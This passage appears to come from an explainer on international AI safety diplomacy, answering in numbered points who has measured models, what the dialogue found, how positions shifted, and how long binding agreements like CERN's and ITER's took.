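2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** Nobody has measured anything jointly. Companies and governments in each country hold their own models and test results. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and outside American evaluators did the investigating.
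3. **What did they find?** The dialogue has published no findings. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could most safely share work on verification and common procedures.
4. **Did any party change its position?** Trump went from refusing to open up American AI in September to promising "joint guardrails" in November, but he gave no details and no shared evidence prompted the change.
5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** There is none yet on testing or on a research facility. CERN's founders needed almost five years to bring a binding agreement into force, and ITER's needed 21 to sign one.
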